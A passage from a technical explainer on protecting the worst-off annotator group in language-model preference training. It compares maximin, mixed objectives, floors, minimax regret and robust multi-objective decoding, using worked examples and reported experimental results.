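| Average objective, all five groups | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| Maximin, all five groups | 0.098 | 0.098 |

The maximin policy uses 96% of its KL budget on the fifth group. That group gains 0.093 compared with the average objective, while every other group loses about 0.40. The price of fairness is 75.5%, although the groups are equally large and no group wants the opposite of what another wants. If the developer first divides each group's reward by that group's maximum, every group gets 45% of its maximum and the price is zero in those units.

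The loss is smaller when the groups' preferences overlap. If only two groups remain, with maximum gains of 1 and 0.1 and arrows 60 degrees apart, maximin follows the weaker group's arrow exactly. The stronger group still gains 0.5, half its maximum, because the two arrows partly align.

Each group's Gibbs distribution is the closed-form best policy for its reward. Mukherjee and colleagues prove a lemma that the worst-off group is the one whose Gibbs distribution has the highest entropy, meaning that it spreads probability most evenly. This links being worst-off to having weak preferences. With $\beta=0.5$ and two responses that the reference model produces equally often, a group's best policy gives the better response 88% of the time if the rewards differ by 1, but only 55% of the time if they differ by 0.1. The lemma cannot hold for arbitrary rewards, because adding a constant to one group's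 rewards can change whether it is worst-off without changing its Gibbs distribution. But when the groups' rewards share a zero point, a group with flat preferences has little to gain from any policy and will often be the worst-off.

A group's learned reward can be flat because its members care little about the choice, because they care a good deal but answer carelessly, or because they disagree among themselves. These cases call for different responses. If members care little, a policy shaped mostly by their preferences is hard to defend. If they disagree, their preferences can partly cancel out. When the arrows of a group's two halves are 120 degrees apart, for example, the average arrow has a length of only 0.5. This could well happen in groups defined by country, because people within each country differed widely in the survey. Maximin would then give priority to the most divided group,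 though moving in its average direction satisfies neither half very well.

Preference comparisons alone cannot separate these cases, because their scale reflects how consistently people choose as well as how strongly they feel. Using ready-made reward models for different groups does not help. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) compared eight leading reward models and found that they did not all use the same scale, and that every model gave significantly different average scores to different demographic groups. Such differences can determine which group a minimum rule protects.

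The training algorithm can make the loss larger. A pure minimum rule trains only on the worst-off group at each step, and Srewa and colleagues worry that learning may stall once that group improves. If the worst-off group can hardly improve, the model may never be trained on the other groups.

### When the reward model of a small group is wrong

A small group may also look hard to satisfy because the developer doesn't know what the group wants. When each group has its own reward model, Mukherjee and colleagues' upper bound on the model's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N_u}$, where $N_u$ is the number of comparisons from group $u$. If a group supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, its bound is ten times as high as it would be with all 10,000. The bound also depends on what the comparisons cover, since a group's reward model learns nothing about tone if none of the group's pairs differed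 in tone.

The two-group model shows what such an error does. Let the groups be 90 degrees apart with a 90:10 split, and suppose that the smaller group's learned arrow has a correlation of only 0.5 with its true one. The rest of the learned arrow is noise that points towards something nobody wants. The developer trains both policies on these learned rewards:

| Smaller group's reward | Smaller group's gain from maximin | Larger group's loss from maximin | Price |
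|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.60 | 0.29 | 21.9% |
| Half right (correlation 0.5) | 0.30 | 0.29 | 25.4% |
| Pure noise | 0 | 0.29 | 28.9% |

The error halves the benefit to the smaller group, while the larger group loses as much as before. If the estimate of the smaller group's preferences is pure noise, maximin still uses half of its KL budget on that estimate, and the group gains nothing. The average objective is much less sensitive to the error because it weights that group's reward at only 10%.

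Mukherjee and colleagues' experiment on school maths problems shows how large the damage can be. A maximin policy trained on the true scores gave the minority 0.415, and the table compares this with the results of policies trained on learned rewards.

| Minority's share of the data | Minority score | Share of the true-score result | Win rate against the true-score policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.239 | 58% | 19.9% |
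| 5% | 0.137 | 33% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 0.194 | 47% | 11.4% |
| 15% | 0.317 | 76% | 30.5% |
| 20% | 0.296 | 71% | 31.7% |

Even at 20%, the minority lost more than a quarter of the score that maximin could have given it. As in the film-review task, none of this loss is a price of fairness.

Errors can also make maximin protect the wrong group. Suppose five groups are equally well off. The developer estimates the average reward of four of them with a standard error of 0.05, and that of the fifth, a small group, with a standard error of 0.5. The small group will appear to be worst-off about 46% of the time, instead of the 20% expected if all the standard errors were equal. A reward model's error stays the same throughout training, so training keeps adjusting the policy to close a gap that does not exist.

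Mukherjee and colleagues also calculate how many comparisons are enough to identify the worst-off group reliably. The number grows roughly as $1/\Delta^4$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in entropy between that group's Gibbs distribution and the next group's, so halving $\Delta$ multiplies the number by about 16. They describe these comparisons as data the maximin objective requires beyond what ordinary preference training needs. The number may be higher than necessary when two groups are almost equally badly off, since mistaking one for the other then does little harm.

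## Can the loss be reduced while still protecting the worst-off group?

A developer can always secure half of the worst-off group's gain from maximin with at most half of the loss in average satisfaction. Tossing a coin on each prompt to choose between the average model and the maximin model puts average satisfaction exactly halfway between the two and lifts the worst-off group at least halfway. Training can often do better. For two groups split 90:10 whose preferences are at right angles, full maximin lowers average satisfaction by 21.9% and the coin toss lowers it by 11.0%. A policy trained to secure half of the gain lowers it by only 4.8%, because average satisfaction falls fastest as the policy approaches full maximin.

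### Mixing the average with the worst case

Ramesh and colleagues concede that maximin may be overly conservative, and in an appendix they mix it with the average. Let $L_g(\pi)$ be the DPO loss of group $g$, $\mu_g$ a fixed weight for that group and $\chi$ a number between 0 and 1. The developer then minimises

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g\mu_gL_g(\pi)+\chi\max_gL_g(\pi)\;=\;\max_\alpha\sum_g\big[(1-\chi)\mu_g+\chi\alpha_g\big]L_g(\pi).$$

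At $\chi=0$ this is the average objective, and at $\chi=1$ it is the maximin one. For values in between, the weights $\alpha_g$ still move towards the groups with the highest losses, but the right-hand side shows that group $g$'s total weight stays between $(1-\chi)\mu_g$ and $(1-\chi)\mu_g+\chi$. With five equally weighted countries and $\chi=0.5$, each country gets between 10% and 60% of the weight.

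These limits help when training can hardly lower a group's high loss, as with the hurried annotators. With two equally weighted groups and $\chi=0.5$, the other group keeps at least a quarter of the weight.

If the developer mixes rewards instead of losses, the worst-off group is guaranteed to gain at least $(1-\chi)/\chi$ points for every point of average utility lost relative to the average policy. Otherwise, the average policy would score higher on the mixed objective. At $\chi=0.2$, the group gains at least four points for each point lost. This does not guarantee that the group reaches any particular level. The table applies the mixture to the two groups at right angles, with each group's gain measured from the reference model.

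| $\chi$ | Larger group | Smaller group | Price | Share of the worst-group gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.7% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 3.4% | 42% |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 8.7% | 66% |
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 17.2% | 90% |
| 0.45 or more | 0.71 | 0.71 | 21.9% | 100% |

More than half of the range of $\chi$ gives plain maximin here, and the useful range depends on the groups. The opening example without a compromise, where 70% like long answers and 30% like short ones, has no useful range. The mixed policy always writes long answers when $\chi$ is below 0.286 and switches directly to an even mixture above that value.

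Ramesh and colleagues leave the tuning of $\chi$ for future work. In their simulation, a higher $\chi$ raised the average loss even when the two groups had the same taste. To tune $\chi$, a developer would need a training run for each value tried and a group label on every comparison.

### Setting a floor

The developer can also fix the level of protection and let the average absorb the rest. The objective is then

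$$\max_\pi\sum_uw_uU_u(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad U_u(\pi)\ge f\ \text{ for every group } u,$$

where $f$ is the floor. The floor cannot exceed what the worst-off group gets under maximin, because no policy gives every group more than that.

For the two groups at right angles, a floor of 0.5 gives the smaller group 0.5 and the larger one 0.866. This lowers average satisfaction by 8.4% and gives the smaller group about 65% of the worst-group gain. Raising the floor to the maximin level of 0.707 would secure the other 35% but increase the loss by another 13.5 percentage points.

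One way to train such a policy is to add weight to any group below the floor and gradually remove it once the group is above the floor. In this example, training settles with the smaller group weighted as if it were 36.6% of the population instead of 10%. The result is nearly the same as with $\chi=0.3$, but the developer chose a level of satisfaction instead of guessing which weight would produce it.

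A floor can also reach compromises that a mixed objective misses. In the example of long and short answers, a floor of 0.25 makes the model write short answers a quarter of the time. This lowers average satisfaction by 14.3% and achieves half of the worst-group gain.

The most defensible floor may be zero gain over the reference model, so that preference training leaves no group worse off than before. If the groups' preferences are 120 degrees apart, again with a 90:10 split, maximizing the average lowers the smaller group's satisfaction by 0.41. Preventing that loss reduces the average by 8.8% from its maximum, compared with 41.5% for full maximin. The smaller group gains nothing from training, though, and its members may not think that fair.

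If a floor is too high to reach, the extra weight keeps growing and training never settles. For example, a floor of 0.5 is impossible with a 90% majority and nine small groups whose preferences are all unrelated, because even maximin gives each of the ten groups only 0.32. To set a reachable floor, the developer needs an estimate of the maximin level, which may take another training run. The floor also guarantees only the learned reward. If a small group's reward model has a correlation of 0.5 with what the group really wants, and the rest is noise, a floor of 0.5 gives the group a true gain of about 0.25.

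Constraints of this kind don't have to be imposed during training. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) cites a method by Chehade and co-authors that applies user-specified constraints while the model generates text.

### Minimising the largest regret

A single floor for everyone doesn't account for how much each group could gain. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, compare each group's result with the best it could get. A group's regret is roughly its alignment gap, which is how far it falls short of what it would get from a policy trained for it alone, so it doesn't depend on where the reward scale's zero is set. The developer minimises the largest regret across groups.

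Chidambaram and colleagues argue for regret with an example of two users and three responses:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Second user | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Maximin chooses response 3, because it raises the lowest reward from 0.01 to 0.02. The second user's reward drops from 10 to 1, and the average falls by 90%. Minimising the largest regret leads to response 2, which lowers the first user's reward by 0.01.

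The example is convincing if the numbers measure how much people care, but regret still depends on the scale of the rewards. The careful and hurried annotators from the section on measurement have reward gaps of 4 and 1, although they care equally. If they want opposite responses, minimising the largest regret chooses the careful group's preferred response 80% of the time. Maximin, with each group's disliked response set to zero, chooses it 20% of the time. Both percentages result from the difference in reward scale, which has no bearing on what the groups deserve.

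Dividing each group's rewards by its maximum removes this problem, but it also makes minimax regret equivalent to maximin. Each group's regret becomes one minus its share of its maximum, so minimising the largest regret is the same as maximising the smallest share. For the two groups at right angles, whose maxima are equal, minimax regret, maximin and proportional fairness all have a price of 21.9%.

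Regret therefore lowers the price only by giving less priority to groups that can gain little. The previous section had five equally large groups with unrelated preferences, four of which could gain up to 1 and the fifth only 0.1. The rules treat them very differently:

| Policy | Each of the first four groups | Fifth group | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average objective | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0% |
| Minimax regret | 0.50 | 0 | 0.1% |
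| Mixture, $\chi=0.5$ | 0.48 | 0.029 | 2.9% |
| Floor of 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.050 | 11.0% |
| Maximin | 0.098 | 0.098 | 75.5% |

Minimax regret gives the fifth group nothing, because its regret can never exceed 0.1 while the others' regret is 0.5. This is reasonable if the fifth group's reward is weak because its members don't much mind, but it leaves them unprotected if they answered carelessly or the model learned their reward badly. A floor of 0.05 gives the fifth group nearly half of what it would gain under maximin, for about a seventh of the loss in average satisfaction.

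Chidambaram and colleagues' method doesn't need group labels or a separate reward model. Like MaxMin-RLHF, it infers the groups by expectation-maximisation, but it trains one policy per group with DPO, weighting each annotator's comparisons by the probability that the annotator belongs to that group.

The regrets can be calculated from the trained policies, because a policy trained with DPO can be used to calculate its group's reward gaps. The developer samples responses from every group's policy and scores them with every other group's policy, which gives a table of how much each group loses under each policy. A small calculation then finds the probabilities of choosing each policy that minimize the largest regret. This requires no further training, but the developer has to store and run all the models.

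Choosing among existing policies can miss a good compromise. In the opening example, the best mixture of the two groups' policies gives each group 0.5, but an answer with a summary at the top would give both 0.8. Chidambaram and colleagues also describe how to train a new policy to minimize the largest regret. This could find that answer, but it requires another training run.

Chidambaram and colleagues published a revised version of the paper in 2026. Its tests used two sets of simulated annotators. One set came from four countries and answered survey questions in proportion to real national opinion, and the other had three personalities. The table gives regret for the groups the method inferred. The means are calculated from the published values, in which negative regret is recorded as zero.

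| Policy | Largest regret, countries | Mean, countries | Largest regret, personalities | Mean, personalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | 1.73 | 0.43 | 3.44 | 1.30 |
| Ordinary DPO on pooled data | 3.18 | 0.99 | 4.14 | 1.40 |
| Even mixture of the group policies | 3.54 | 2.25 | 6.26 | 5.37 |

Minimax regret has the lowest mean regret as well as the lowest maximum. This is encouraging, but neither baseline was trained to maximise the average of the groups' rewards, so the test doesn't measure how much average reward is lost by protecting the worst-off group. The paper's claim that regret almost halved in the personality test is true relative to the even mixture, but the reduction relative to pooled DPO is 17%. In the country test, all the remaining regret fell on Mexico, which supplied 30% of the data, while Britain, which supplied 15%, had none.

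Inferring the groups creates its own problem. Two of the three personalities were exact opposites, and each annotator gave only one preference. If half a population ranks three responses with rewards of 2, 0 and −2 and the other half has the reverse, every pair splits 50:50, as it would if everyone were indifferent. One comparison per annotator therefore can't distinguish the two populations, however many annotators there are. Having annotators choose among all three responses can, because the middle one is the favourite 12% of the time in the divided population and 33% of the time in the indifferent one.

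In the test, models trained on pairs ranked the opposed personalities' choices correctly 51.5% and 55.0% of the time, barely above chance. Three-way choices raised both to 58.4%, still far below the 76.0% and 77.3% with the true labels. A developer who doesn't know the groups therefore needs three-way choices or many varied comparisons from each annotator.

### Breaking ties in favour of the other groups

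Policies that are equally good for the worst-off group can have very different results for everyone else. In the earlier example with three countries and two survey statements, choosing the better of two maximin solutions raises average satisfaction from 0.7 to 0.8 without making the worst-off countries any worse off.

To break such ties, the developer can find the highest level that every group can reach, then maximise the average without letting any group fall below it. The stricter rule of Bertsimas and colleagues next raises the second-lowest group. This may leave a slightly lower average, but it protects groups that are only just better off than the worst.

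Setting $\chi$ slightly below 1 can also reduce the loss, and it takes less compute because it needs only one training run. With rewards and $\chi=0.99$, the worst-off group can lose at most about 0.01 points for every point the average gains. All groups keep some weight throughout training, so the model keeps learning about the others even when the worst-off group can hardly improve.

Tie-breaking does not reduce the price when the groups compete for the same limited change. For example, the two groups at right angles have only one maximin policy, so there is no tie to break. Ties are more likely when the worst-off group has already reached its own maximum or when the model is told which group it is answering. Exact ties will be rare in practice because learned rewards contain errors, so the developer has to accept a small tolerance. In the right-angle example, lowering the floor by 0.01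 near the maximin policy reduces the price by about 0.9 percentage points.

### Applying maximin while the model writes

All of these rules can guide training, but a developer can also leave the model unchanged and choose among the continuations it generates. Son and colleagues do this in robust multi-objective decoding (RMOD). The reference model generates 16 continuations, each 16 tokens long. For every objective, such as helpfulness or safety, a value function predicts the reward that the finished response would get if each continuation were added. The algorithm picks one continuation, adds it to the response and repeats these steps.

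Before each choice, it looks for the weights $w_g$ that minimise

$$\log\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\exp\Big(\lambda\sum_gw_gV_g(z)\Big)\Big],$$

where $z$ is a continuation, $V_g(z)$ is its predicted reward on objective $g$, and $\lambda$ sets how far the policy may move from the reference model. These are the least favourable weights for the policy. At the exact solution, every objective with a positive weight has the same expected reward, and an objective that is already doing better gets no weight.

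The practical algorithm then takes the continuation with the highest weighted score, whereas the exact solution chooses at random. As a result, the algorithm can miss a compromise between groups. Suppose three continuations are equally likely under the reference model and have predicted rewards of (3, 0), (1.4, 1.4) and (0, 3) for two groups. By symmetry the two groups' weights are equal, so the scores are 1.5, 1.4 and 1.5, and the algorithm never picks the second continuation. Later continuations may make up for this, since the neglected group will then get more weight.

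In the tests, a low $\lambda$ left the weights nearly equal and a high one concentrated them on the objective with the lowest reward, so $\lambda$ worked much like $\chi$. This is probably because the algorithm starts from equal weights and makes a limited number of updates, which are smaller when $\lambda$ is low. The exact solution for a very small $\lambda$ would instead put all the weight on the objective with the lowest reward.

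Son and colleagues compared RMOD with the same procedure using equal weights, keeping the value functions and reference model the same. On prompts that test helpfulness and harmlessness, with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, RMOD raised the worst-case reward from 1.12 to 1.27. The upper bounds on KL distance were almost the same, at 27.7 and 28.1. This is one of the cleaner comparisons of the two objectives, although it balances helpfulness and harmlessness rather than the interests of different groups of people. The average rewards appear only in charts, so the exact difference in average reward is not available.

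The difference between RMOD and equal weighting was smaller when GPT-4o scored each response separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Son and colleagues counted a response as a win if the lower of its two scores beat the lower of the two scores for the reference model's response. RMOD won on 59.1% of 1,024 prompts and equal weighting won on 57.6%. A gap of 1.5 percentage points on that many prompts could easily be due to chance.

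On another dataset, Son and colleagues dropped safety and kept four aims that tended to rise together. RMOD then had a higher average reward than equal weighting on each of the four. No policy can score higher on every aim than the policy with the best possible average at the same KL distance, so decoding with equal weights evidently doesn't reach the best average either.

The minimum rule did worse when it chose among complete responses using the reward models directly. With 16 responses, picking the one with the highest minimum reward won 52.6% of prompts on the worst-case measure, compared with 57% for picking the one with the highest average. The minimum rule also trailed with 2, 4 and 8 responses. Son and colleagues attribute this to the harmlessness reward model, whose highest-scoring responses did not look especially harmless to the judge. Ranking responses by their lowest score makes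 such errors more damaging, as the British consensus experiment also suggested.

*Swiss-Knife* (2026) addresses the related problem of always picking the top-scoring candidate. It proves that combining rewards through pairwise comparisons of candidates limits the effect of corrupted rewards, while their effect on a top-score rule is unlimited. It reports 47% less toxicity, according to a judge, than a deterministic selection baseline. The developer sets the weights on the aims, so the worst-off aim is protected only if those weights protect it.

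Computing the least favourable weights adds less than 4.5% to the time for decoding with value functions, but that kind of decoding is already slow. RMOD took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, about ten times the 0.32 seconds of ordinary generation. Son and colleagues recovered the speed by fine-tuning the model on RMOD's responses to 16,000 prompts. The resulting model had a 57.9% win rate on the worst-case measure, but producing it required the retraining that RMOD was meant to avoid.

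RMOD works without information about who is asking. Son and colleagues consider this an advantage because this information is often missing, and demographic data may not predict what an individual wants. A developer who wanted to protect annotator groups instead of aims would still need a reward model and a value function for each group. RMOD also applies the minimum to each prompt separately, which can lower the average without helping any group overall.
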